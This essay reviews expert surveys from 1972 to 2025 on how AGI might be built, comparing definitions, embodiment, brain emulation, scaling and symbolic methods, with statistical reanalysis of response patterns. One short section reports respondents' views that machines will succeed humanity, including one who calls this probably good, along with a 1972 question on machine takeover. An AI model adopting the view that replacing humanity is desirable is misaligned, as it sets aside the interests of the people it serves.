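# Expert Survey Views on the Routes to AGI: Embodied Agents, Non-Human Intelligence and Humanity as a Transient Stage

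## What AGI means and what the experts were asked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike a narrow system, which does one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can build AGI, how soon, and by what means. Survey organisers have put these questions to people in the field since 1972. The predicted dates get most of the attention, but several organisers also asked how AGI would come about. The answers include robots that learn by moving around in the world, copies of the human brain, and larger versions of existing AI models.

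Many of the surveys do not use the term AGI. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a 2012–2013 questionnaire that deliberately avoided it. A small group of researchers already held conferences under that name, and Müller and Bostrom did not want their questions to sound like that group's. They used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead. HLMI has become the usual survey term for human-level AI, though later organisers changed the definition. Superintelligence goes further and means machine intelligence that greatly exceeds every human in most fields.

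Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, treat AGI as a family of related concepts. Some define AGI by the work it can do, as in the phrase "most economically valuable work" in the charter of the AI company OpenAI. Others define it by whether it matches a well-educated adult in abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception, by whether it automates AI research, or by whether it affects society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A machine could meet one of these definitions without meeting another.

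### Whether the definition calls for a body

Müller and Bostrom defined an HLMI for their respondents as a machine that equals or beats the typical person in most human professions. Their wording does not make clear whether physical jobs such as carpentry count. Some respondents raised the issue in comments collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the website of the conference from which Müller and Bostrom drew part of their sample. Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition presupposed android robots, since a program could be an ordinary accountant or lawyer but could not play professional tennis without a body. Argyris Dentsoras assumed that HLMI should cover physical as well as mental activities, and concluded that it depends on progress in engineering.

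The word "most" is also ambiguous. An anonymous respondent pointed out that the target is easier to meet if "scientist" counts as one profession than if it counts as hundreds, one of them "nuclear fission researcher". Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify whether they meant most professions or the professions most working people do. On the second reading, farming, building, cleaning and nursing count heavily, so the machine needs something like hands.

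The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every "primarily non-physical" occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The panellists estimated when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, likewise uses AGI to mean AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level".

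A program that did accounting, legal work and programming but no physical work could meet the 2026 definition and still fail the 2012 one. Someone who thinks robotics will advance more slowly than software can therefore consistently give an early date for the first and a late date for the second. The 2026 definition is harder in another way, because it requires the performance of an excellent professional in every desk job, while the 2012 definition required that of a typical human in most jobs.

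The largest of these surveys includes physical work in its definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 and defined HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked some respondents when machines could take over every *occupation* on the same terms. Respondents as a group put a 50% chance on the first by 2047 and on the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain this gap of about 70 years, though differences in the questions leading up to the two items may account for some of it. The gap is several times larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a shift that drew much more comment. Specialists also confuse the definitions. When Sarma and colleagues discuss the gap, they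 attach the 2012 definition to the 2023 survey.

The table also includes an earlier poll of people at a conference in Oxford, *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), which covered only cognitive tasks.

| Survey | Term | What the machine must do | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | Substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including creative science and social skills | Left out |
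| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI | Do most professions as well as a typical human | Unclear |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers, unaided | Included |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical tasks, within a cost limit | Left out |

### The routes

**Embodied agents.** Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts on its surroundings. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), has a chapter on the idea. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter, presents the strong version of the view as a hypothesis that intelligence emerges, in evolution and in each individual's development, from the continuing interaction of a body with a real environment. Part of the argument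 concerns grounding, the link between a system's words and the things they refer to. Text leaves out the mundane knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and on this view only interaction can supply it. The weaker version is an engineering claim that systems such as self-driving cars and factory robots have to deal with the physical world to do their jobs, however intelligence originates.

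**Whole brain emulation**, also called "uploading", means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Several respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey expected animal brains to be emulated first, and said that emulating a monkey or a dog would be the sign that human-level machines were at most five years away.

**Brain-inspired AI** borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. For example, Hiroshi Yamakawa, then at Fujitsu Laboratories, commented on the PT-AI page that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, offers an account of what the basal ganglia do. He hoped researchers would explain the remaining brain regions in the same way and then program the result.

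**De novo AI.** Designers on this route try to produce intelligence directly, without modelling the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom told their respondents that "human brains and artificial brains are related as birds are to planes".

**Scaling** means improving AI by giving existing kinds of model more computing power, data and training. It appeals to people because models' abilities grow fairly predictably with computing resources, which Sarma and colleagues count among the main signs of progress. But van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 76% of respondents to the AAAI's own survey thought scaling alone was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

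These five answers can overlap because they address different questions. Embodiment concerns what a system is connected to, resemblance to the brain concerns its design, and scaling concerns how its makers improve it. A robot run by a very large neural network involves all three, and engineers already adapt language models to write plans for robots. Artificial neural networks are also hard to classify, since they were first inspired by nerve cells but have since diverged from them. On Sandberg and Bostrom's form, two respondents who expected the same machine might well have chosen differently, one circling "substantially inspired by biology" and the other "completely artificial".

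Müller and Bostrom allowed for combinations by letting respondents choose as many of 17 options as they liked. The list had no option for scaling, but it had separate ones for faster hardware, large datasets and artificial neural networks, which are roughly its ingredients. The survey therefore doesn't show how many experts in 2012 foresaw the combination. David Weinbaum wrote in a comment that no single discipline or approach would be enough. He thought some merger of people and machines was more likely to lead to superhuman intelligence than most attempts to build it in a machine alone.

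### Two further claims

Some respondents described the resulting AGI as well as the route to it. One claim is that its intelligence will not be human-like, meaning that its inner workings, errors or aims will differ markedly from a person's, so its dealings with people will be hard to predict. Pei Wang, who works on general AI, argued on the PT-AI page that a machine's experience will be very different from a human's, so the two will solve different problems and their behaviour will be similar only at an abstract level. Claudius Gros argued that intelligence does not determine a machine's motives, and that nobody can judge the impact of human-level AI without some idea of what the robots will do with their time.

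The other claim is that humanity is a transient stage that intelligent machines will succeed. David Davenport thought superior machines were more likely to replace humanity than to coexist peacefully with it, provided humanity did not destroy itself first, and compared the change to the step from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*. Davenport added that this would probably be a good thing, a separate judgement that someone who accepts the forecast could still reject.

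Standard survey questions are poor at detecting the view that humanity is a transient stage. Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-run impact "on humanity" on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad, with the bad end defined as existential catastrophe. Someone who expects humanity to be replaced and welcomes it has no obvious place on that scale. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, but this differs from succession because people could lose control of their affairs and go on existing for a very long time.

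### How it was built, how it thinks, how it treats people

Comments like these tend to mix claims about a system's origin, how it thinks and how it behaves towards people, and each kind of claim needs separate evidence. Leslie Smith used origin to predict thinking, arguing that human intelligence grew out of the need to survive, whereas people design machines for other purposes, so the two would differ even if engineers modelled the machine on the brain. Tijn van der Zant, who builds robots, used origin to predict behaviour, and expected an intelligence descended from household robots to want to help people and one descended from military projects to be far more dangerous. Knud Thomsen used thinking to predict behaviour, arguing that a rational machine would see that destroying its makers and foundations was imprudent.

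Each of these steps may be right, but each adds an assumption. An exact emulation of a human brain would think like a human, and humans have treated one another very badly. A machine that works in a completely alien way might be as dependable as a pocket calculator. How a machine treats people also depends on who controls it. Bill Hibbard's main fear was that AI would let a small group of people dominate the rest, which could happen with a perfectly obedient machine of any design.

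### What each kind of evidence can show

A survey is evidence of what people believe. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of the field, not to obtain well-founded predictions. But a survey can misrepresent even beliefs if the people who answer differ from those who don't, a bias called self-selection. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to fill in their form because he thought the exercise was biased. Only 31% of those invited responded, ranging from 10% of a Greek professional association to 65% of people at a conference on AGI. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the non-respondents and got three more replies, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views. The problem is worse for questions about routes to AGI. In the AAAI survey, just 31% of the 475 respondents chose to answer the section on embodied AI, and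 about three-quarters of those called the subject at least somewhat relevant to their own research.

Grace and colleagues paid their participants and told them little in advance about the subject. They found no large bias from participation, although only 15% of the people they contacted took part. Fewer than 8% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would come, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have dominated the sample, but most answers came from people who had not studied the matter much. The phrasing of the questions also affected the answers. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when the researchers supplied the probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they supplied the years and asked for probabilities. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, experts in AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting, though few people are better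 placed to make an educated guess.

Theoretical conclusions are only as good as the assumptions behind them. Mackworth's chapter argues that an agent that only watches will typically learn which things go together, while one that can act is able to test what causes what. But Mackworth calls embodiment sufficient for learning causes and "not strictly necessary", so the argument doesn't prove that a general intelligence needs a body. Numerical models also depend on their inputs. Sarma and colleagues describe a well-known model by Ajeya Cotra, which compares the growth of computing power with estimates of how much the brain uses. In 2020 it gave a median date of about 2050 for AGI, but it gives a date near 2030 when analysts use later trends.

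In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of having a body by training the same learning program with and without one while keeping everything else equal. The result holds for that program, that body and those tasks, and applying it to systems a million times larger requires a separate argument. Roboticists also say that simulated agents are "doomed to succeed", because the simulator may leave out the difficulties that defeat a real robot.

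Deployed systems show what happened at full scale and outside the laboratory, but they rarely show why. A new model usually arrives with more computing power, more data, different training and better engineering all at once, and no one tests what would have happened without just one of them. If a machine without a body reaches a capability first, that refutes the claim that a body was indispensable for reaching it, but it leaves open whether an embodied machine with the same budget would have done better. The timing of deployment can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, often inside one company, from its wide use and its effects on society. They note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors. A shortage of robots in homes and hospitals may therefore reflect price, regulation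 or caution as much as any limit on what engineers can build.

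## Multiple-choice surveys from 1972 to 2013

Respondents to five early surveys chose from fixed answers, which makes the results easy to count. Three took place at a conference, and the largest of the five had 170 replies. The questions about routes changed from survey to survey, so the answers don't form a trend.

### How closely to follow the brain

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He gave no response rate and little else about the method. According to *Michie Survey*, a page from AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Respondents estimated how long it would take computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the results from his graph as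 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people, not percentages.

The poll had no question about bodies or types of program. Its two most relevant items were about what machine intelligence would contribute to the study of the brain, and what the study of the brain would contribute to machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom mention these items without giving the answers. Michie himself compared AI to aerodynamics, which people associate with aeroplanes although it applies equally to birds, and he wanted a theory of intelligence that would cover both brains and machines. He also thought robotics was the most complex problem researchers had attempted, although it looks the simplest. He argued that everyone is a grandmaster at walking around and handling objects, so nobody notices how much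 skill it takes.

The brain came up again in July 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that launched the field. The audience included the surviving participants from 1956, many other prominent researchers, and a group of graduate students whom DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid to attend. They voted on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days, using wireless handsets. The organisers never published the results, but Müller, who had attended, and Bostrom later obtained the data and printed three of the questions. Two concerned the earliest date at which people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought in a machine. One of these was about the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", and the other about its architecture, or how it organises and controls itself. The third concerned the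 earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence.

| Earliest date | Understand the mental steps (89 votes) | Understand the architecture (110 votes) | Machines simulate every aspect of intelligence (123 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 10% | 14% | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 21% | 22% | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 29% | 40% | 41% |
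| Never | 21% | 14% | 41% |

The 18% at the top of the first column includes five people who thought we already understood enough in 2006.

Nearly half the voters thought that within 50 years we would know enough about the brain to simulate thought, but only 19% expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence by then. Fewer people voted on the brain questions, but abstentions are unlikely to explain the gap, because 44 people gave a date within 50 years for understanding the mental steps and only 23 did so for the machine. Some voters may have expected the science to arrive long before the machine was built, and others may have taken "every aspect" of human intelligence to be a stricter requirement. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that people may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness, and that many voters were probably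 students.

The answers to these three questions don't show which route the voters favoured. A voter who was sure that engineers would reach human-level AI without studying the brain could still have an opinion on when neuroscientists will understand the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked about the route more directly in January 2011, at a machine intelligence conference in Oxford. They collected 35 paper forms, by their estimate from about 41% of those present. The form asked, "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" and respondents circled the answer they thought most likely. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose "extremely close to biology", which the form explained as whole brain emulation, 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology", and 12 chose "completely artificial".

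It is tempting to read this as a vote against emulation. To check, suppose that the three answers were equally popular among people of this kind, so that each should get about 32/3 = 10.67 votes. The chi-square statistic measures how far the actual votes are from that. For each answer, take the difference between the actual and expected votes, square it, divide by the expected votes, and add up the results:

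χ² = (8 − 10.67)²/10.67 + (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 + (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 ≈ 1.0

There are 2 degrees of freedom, because the total and two of the counts determine the third. The p-value is then e^(−χ²/2) = e^(−0.5), or about 0.6. If there were no preference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in ten, so the poll gives no evidence of a preference among the three.

It doesn't show that opinion was evenly divided either. If 16 people had chosen one answer and 8 had chosen each of the other two, chi-square would have been only 4.0 and p about 0.14, which most researchers would not count as significant. The test also assumes that people answered independently. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that their sample was self-selected and included visiting groups whose members probably held similar views, so the poll contains less information than 32 independent answers would.

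The format also did not record how confident respondents were. Elsewhere on the form they gave probabilities, such as the chance that industry, academia or the military would reach AGI first. On likeness to the brain they could only circle one of three answers, so someone almost indifferent among them counted the same as someone who was certain. Philosophers, AI researchers, computer scientists and others did not differ significantly on this question, so respondents' backgrounds don't help explain the split.

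### Bodies and combined designs

Two years before the Oxford poll, a survey at AGI-09, a conference in Washington in March 2009, included a question about embodiment. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) summarised the survey for the magazine *h+* in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* They report that 21 people took part: eleven academics, including six PhD students; eight researchers at companies and independent organisations; a non-profit administrator; and a patent attorney. Participants filled in the survey on paper and were not anonymous, and Müller and Bostrom list its response rate as unknown. AI Impacts warns in *AGI-09 Survey* that people who attend a conference devoted to building AGI are probably more optimistic than most about how soon it will come.

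The participants considered physical, virtual and minimal embodiment for the first AGIs. A physical AGI would have a robot body, a virtual one would have a body in a simulated world, and a minimal one would stay inside the computer and communicate through text or voice. According to Goertzel and colleagues, a few participants were "highly bullish on robotics" as the right path to AGI in the fairly near term. The rest thought robotics was probably unnecessary.

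That leaves open what the majority thought about bodies in general. A person could believe that an AGI must learn by acting in some environment but that a simulated one would do, so robotics would be optional. Ben Goertzel's essay *Post-Embodied AI* says some experts consider a body thoroughly unnecessary, while others think AI has no chance without one. Goertzel starts from a position between these two and calls embodiment valuable.

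The survey also covered the kind of software. The options were formal neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic (reasoning by rules that can be partly true), evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, and an "integrative design" combining several of these. Probability theory had the most support of the single techniques, but only a few people strongly supported any one of them. A majority favoured an integrative design, according to the journal article on the survey, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011).

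I would be wary of treating that majority as a school of thought.

 

Participants who wanted to add logic to a neural network would choose the integrative option, as would those who wanted to evolve programs around a hand-coded store of knowledge. Both groups agree that one technique won't be enough, but they may agree on nothing else. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that this result contrasted with their own flat one, and that the AGI-09 survey had listed more methods. Their own form also had no option for a combination.

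The organisers of AGI-09 asked participants what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Most expected little benefit. AI Impacts reports that their predicted dates moved by only a few years, though a typing error led some of them to consider $1 billion instead. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, and several preferred modest grants to many groups over one enormous project. This is some evidence that they didn't see resources as the main obstacle. However, the question was about research funding in general, not scaling, and a person could doubt the value of more funding and still expect a great deal from larger models.

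### Seventeen approaches

Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample than one conference could provide, so they emailed invitations to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, with up to two reminders.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Character of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 88 | 43 (49%) | Mostly theorists, often critical of claims that progress will be easy |
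| Two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | Mostly technical researchers who want the field to return to general AI |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | Published AI researchers |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | Senior, mostly technical, with many from the United States |

Müller and Bostrom began by asking about the "research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI", partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve before they gave a date. They drew the options from many sources and attached little importance to the exact list. The numbers of people below are calculated from the percentages, nearly all of which fit a total of 169 respondents.

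| Approach | What it means | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | The study of how minds think, learn and perceive | 47.9% | 81 |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | Designs that join memory, perception, planning and other abilities in one system | 42.0% | 71 |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | Procedures that researchers discover by modelling the brain | 42.0% | 71 |
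| Artificial neural networks | Networks of simple connected units that learn from examples | 39.6% | 67 |
| Faster computing hardware | More powerful machines | 37.3% | 63 |
| Large-scale datasets | More material to learn from | 35.5% | 60 |
| Embodied systems | Systems that sense and act through a body | 34.9% | 59 |
| Other methods, currently completely unknown | Something nobody has thought of yet | 32.5% | 55 |
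| Whole brain emulation | A working copy of a particular brain | 29.0% | 49 |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | Programs that improve through variation and selection | 29.0% | 49 |
| Other methods, known to at least one investigator | Something that exists but is missing from the list | 23.7% | 40 |
| Logic-based systems | Reasoning from explicit facts and rules | 21.3% | 36 |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | The mathematics of the shortest program that produces given data | 20.7% | 35 |
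| No method will ever contribute | HLMI is out of reach | 17.8% | 30 |
| Swarm intelligence | Many simple agents that act together | 13.6% | 23 |
| Robotics | The building and control of robots | 4.1% | 7 |
| Bayesian nets | Diagrams that link events by their probabilities | 2.6% | 4 or 5 |

The percentages add up to about 474, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes. A tick therefore means much less than a circle on the Oxford form, where choosing one answer meant rejecting two others. No approach was ticked by a majority. At least 47.9% of respondents ticked an approach that involved learning from the mind or brain, and the true figure could be far higher because nobody published how the ticks overlapped. The survey had no box for the opposite view, that engineers should ignore the brain. A third of respondents thought that a method not yet invented might be among the biggest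 contributors, which is more than chose emulation.

The 30 people who ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" may not have meant it literally. Only seven respondents chose "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, so at least 23 of the 30 either skipped that question or gave a year for something they had called unreachable. Perhaps they read the option as "no *single* method", which is a much more common opinion.

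The 2.6% in the last row is also a problem, because it does not correspond to any whole number of people out of 169. Four people would be 2.4% and five would be 3.0%. PT-AI's results page has the same figure, which makes a misprint in the article less likely. Whatever the cause, the smallest numbers in the table deserve some caution, including the one for robotics in the row above.

### Why embodied systems beat robotics

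Taken literally, the table shows that 59 people chose embodied systems and 7 chose robotics. People could tick both, yet at least 52 of the 59 left robotics blank. Müller and Bostrom don't explain this difference.

The most likely reason is that "embodied systems" suggests a theory about where intelligence comes from, while "robotics" names an engineering field, much of which concerns motors, grippers and control. Someone who accepts the theory could easily expect robots to benefit from advances in AI without contributing much to them. Embodiment is also broader, because it includes the virtual bodies that the AGI-09 organisers had listed separately. Respondents who had ticked "embodied systems" might also have felt that it covered robotics.

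These explanations are compatible, and the survey can't separate them. So it would be a mistake to cite the 4.1% as proof that experts thought bodies were irrelevant, or the 34.9% as support for building robots. The AGI-09 answers fit the same pattern, with only a few people backing robotics in particular.

### Emulation and the choice of groups

Whole brain emulation was the only approach on which the four groups differed significantly. Overall, 29% of respondents ticked it, including 46% of those from the AGI conferences and none of the most-cited authors.

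We can see where it comes from by counting people. Of the 49 who chose emulation, about 33 came from the AGI conferences (46% of 72). None came from the 29 most-cited authors. The remaining 16 or so must have come from the other two groups, which had 69 respondents between them, a rate of about 23%. The headline figure is an average of these three rates, weighted by how many people happened to reply from each group:

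(72 × 46% + 29 × 0% + 69 × 23%) / 170 ≈ 29%

The share of respondents who selected emulation depends on which groups were surveyed, even if nobody's opinion changes. Without respondents from the AGI conferences, it would have been about 16%. If the 71 of the 100 most-cited authors who did not reply had done so and also left emulation blank, it would have been about 20%. If the survey had included a second AGI meeting of the same size, with the same mix of opinions, it would have risen to 34%. None of these figures is the true level of support among experts, because there is no agreed list of experts for the sample to represent.

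The zero is unlikely to be due to chance. If 29% of the most-cited authors had favoured emulation, the chance of finding none among 29 replies would be about 1 in 20,000. But a true rate of 10% would produce a zero about one time in twenty, so the survey may have missed a small minority. In addition, 71 of the 100 never answered. Respondents who left the box blank may still have thought emulation was possible, but they didn't include it among the approaches they expected to contribute most.

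We can only guess why the groups differed. The most-cited authors may not have regarded emulation as AI research at all, because it would depend on brain scanning and neuroscience and make little use of the methods that made them famous. People who attend a conference on AGI are more likely to have considered unusual ways of building it. Each group had its own reasons to be biased, and higher citation counts don't show which group judged better.

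The figure for embodied systems seems to depend less on who was invited, since Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between groups on any other approach. But the groups were so small that, for an option with about 35% support, the AGI participants and the most-cited authors could have differed by 20 percentage points without the difference being significant.

### Preferred approach and predicted date

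Müller and Bostrom suspected that people who thought embodiment was crucial would expect HLMI later than others did, presumably because bodies take time to build and train. They found no relevant correlation for embodied systems or any other approach. In the 2011 Oxford poll, Sandberg and Bostrom similarly found only three significant correlations among all their questions, and none involved likeness to the brain.

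Experts may have a general sense of how far away human-level AI is that doesn't depend on which research they find promising. The group results are consistent with this. The AGI participants and the most-cited authors disagreed completely about emulation, but their median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2040 and 2050, which is close by the standards of such forecasts.

But the surveys were poorly suited to finding a link between the routes people favoured and the dates they gave. When people tick five boxes each, most of those who favour embodiment also favour several other approaches, which dilutes any effect on their dates. The dates also varied widely. Respondents could enter any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean for the 50% date to 2081, although the median was 2040. If Müller and Bostrom used an ordinary correlation coefficient, a handful of those answers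 could have hidden a modest relationship among everyone else. In the Oxford poll, which had 35 forms and a strict correction for testing many pairs of questions at once, the weakest correlation to pass was 0.64, which is very strong for opinion data. Both surveys could have missed a real difference of five or ten years between supporters of different routes.

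## Surveys and forecasting panels from 2023 to 2026

By 2023 scaling was attracting more money and attention than any other route to AGI. Companies were training ever larger neural networks on ever more text, and the resulting chatbots had millions of users. Müller and Bostrom's survey had not listed scaling as a separate option. The most quoted result from the recent surveys is that 76% of AI researchers doubt scaling will lead to AGI.

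### How many people doubted scaling

That figure comes from AAAI's survey for its March 2025 report. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Most put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of a race to reach AGI, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025). That makes them a very different group from the conference-goers of 2009 and 2012.

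The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the 76% as a share of "respondents". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* both treat it as a share of all 475 people. That is probably wrong, because respondents could choose which of the report's topics to answer questions on, and for most topics, the majority answered none.

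| Topic | Share of the 475 who answered | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Just over 55% | A little over 260 |
| Public perception of AI | 36% | About 171 |
| Ethics and safety | About 34% | About 160 |
| Embodied AI | 31% | About 147 |

The figure of 160 respondents for ethics and safety is inferred from the percentages in that chapter. For example, 49.38%, 71.88% and 55.63% correspond to 79, 115 and 89 people out of 160.

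If turnout for the AGI questions was in the same range, between 147 and 261 people answered them, and between 112 and 198 of those doubted scaling. With 147 answers, the doubters would lose their majority among the 475 only if fewer than 38% of those who skipped the questions shared their doubts, which is half the rate among those who answered. With 261 answers, it would take fewer than 19%. So most of the 475 probably doubted scaling. It is much less certain that the 475 resemble the rest of the field. People in universities rarely have the computers needed to train the largest models, so they may see the limits of scaling more clearly than the companies' staff do, or they may know less about what it can achieve.

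The wording also matters, because the question asked about "scaling up current AI approaches" and Live Science narrowed this to large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. A respondent who expected little from bigger chatbots but a lot from bigger robot-learning systems could have answered the two versions differently. The meaning of "current" also changes over time. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were new. The 76% includes both people who thought AGI needed enormous models plus one more good idea and people who thought the whole approach was a mistake, since both should have answered "unlikely".

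Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, is closer to the second group. He told Live Science that current methods all involve training large feedforward circuits, in which information passes in one direction. He argued that such circuits represent some concepts badly, so they have to be enormous even to approximate them, and they need vast amounts of data but still have gaps. His example was that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs by finding positions in those gaps. The objection has less force against reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and feed them back in as input, so that the same circuit runs many times on one problem.

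In the same article, some respondents cited the failure of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 to appear as a sign that progress had stalled, but OpenAI released it that August. By contrast, Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, AI researchers included, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the AAAI report, found that 79% of those who answered its questions said that perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality, and treats this as evidence of hype. But the statement they rejected did not specify whether perceptions were too high or too low, so someone with Kautz's opinion could have rejected it as well.

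### Neural networks and symbolic methods

RTInsights reports that even more respondents, 84%, thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. The usual proposal is to add symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit rules and logical relations, such as "if it is a cat, it is a mammal".

AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. The headline result was that 61.8% said at least half. The full distribution is more even than this suggests:

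| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| At least half, but under 75% | 37.0% |
| 75% or more | 24.8% |

"Half" is ambiguous here because it could refer to lines of code, computing time, or the number of important steps. The respondents also defined reasoning loosely. Only 23.7% said a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% said it must guarantee correct results. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% (61.8 minus 23.7) wanted reasoning to be half symbolic or more without thinking it required a formal system and solver.

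Neural and symbolic AI have also become harder to tell apart. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes Program-Aided Language, a project in which a language model translates a problem into Python, runs the program, and puts the result back into words. Python is symbolic, so strictly speaking this is not a neural network alone. A respondent in the 84% might therefore have expected AGI to come from a large language model with access to a computer, which most people would call scaling.

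There is some evidence for the hybrid approach. Jiayuan Mao, who did her doctorate at MIT, built a system in which a neural network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about how they relate, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says that a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. The hybrid needs a tenth as many, and with a hundredth it still reaches 92%. But the task suits rules unusually well, because "behind" and "green" have clear meanings in a tidy scene. Everyday knowledge is messier. The Cyc project has been writing common sense down as logical statements since 1984 and has more than 25 million of them. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who uses symbolic methods where they help her robots, calls the attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

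Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks that adding hand-made symbolic parts is probably a mistake. He argues that since the 1950s, general methods given more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems with human knowledge built in. Because he believes most researchers have kept making this same mistake, he would expect a majority to disagree with him, so a survey can't settle the question.

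### What 147 people thought about bodies

The embodiment questions drew the lowest known turnout, about 147 people. Their answers were:

| Question | Result | People |
|---|---|---|
| Is embodiment important for the future of AI research? | 75% agreed or strongly agreed | About 110 |
| Does embodied AI research require robotics, or will simulated worlds do? | 20% called robotics essential | About 29 |
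| | 52% called robotics useful | About 76 |
| Is artificial evolution a promising route to embodied AI? | 35% agreed or strongly agreed | About 51 |
| Do ideas about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy help? | 80% agreed or strongly agreed | About 118 |

The 110 respondents who thought embodiment important make up 23% of everyone who took the survey. That share would rise to 92% if everyone who skipped the section had agreed with them, and stay at 23% if none had. The same calculation applies to the scaling result, but skipped questions are a greater concern for embodiment because people who find it unimportant have an obvious reason to skip questions about it. Skipping questions about AGI doesn't suggest any particular opinion on scaling.

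AAAI reports that 72% saw a role for robotics, a figure that combines "useful" and "essential" answers. The "essential" answers matter more for the dispute over routes, and 29 people gave them, 6% of the full sample. But the question was about what embodied AI research requires. A roboticist could think that embodiment can't be studied properly in a simulator and still expect a program with no body to reach AGI first. As at AGI-09, someone who called robotics only useful might still have thought a simulated body necessary.

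Neither question covered whether AGI needs a body, so the AAAI survey doesn't show how many of its 475 respondents believe it does. A question on this would have been useful, because the respondents were well placed to answer it.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

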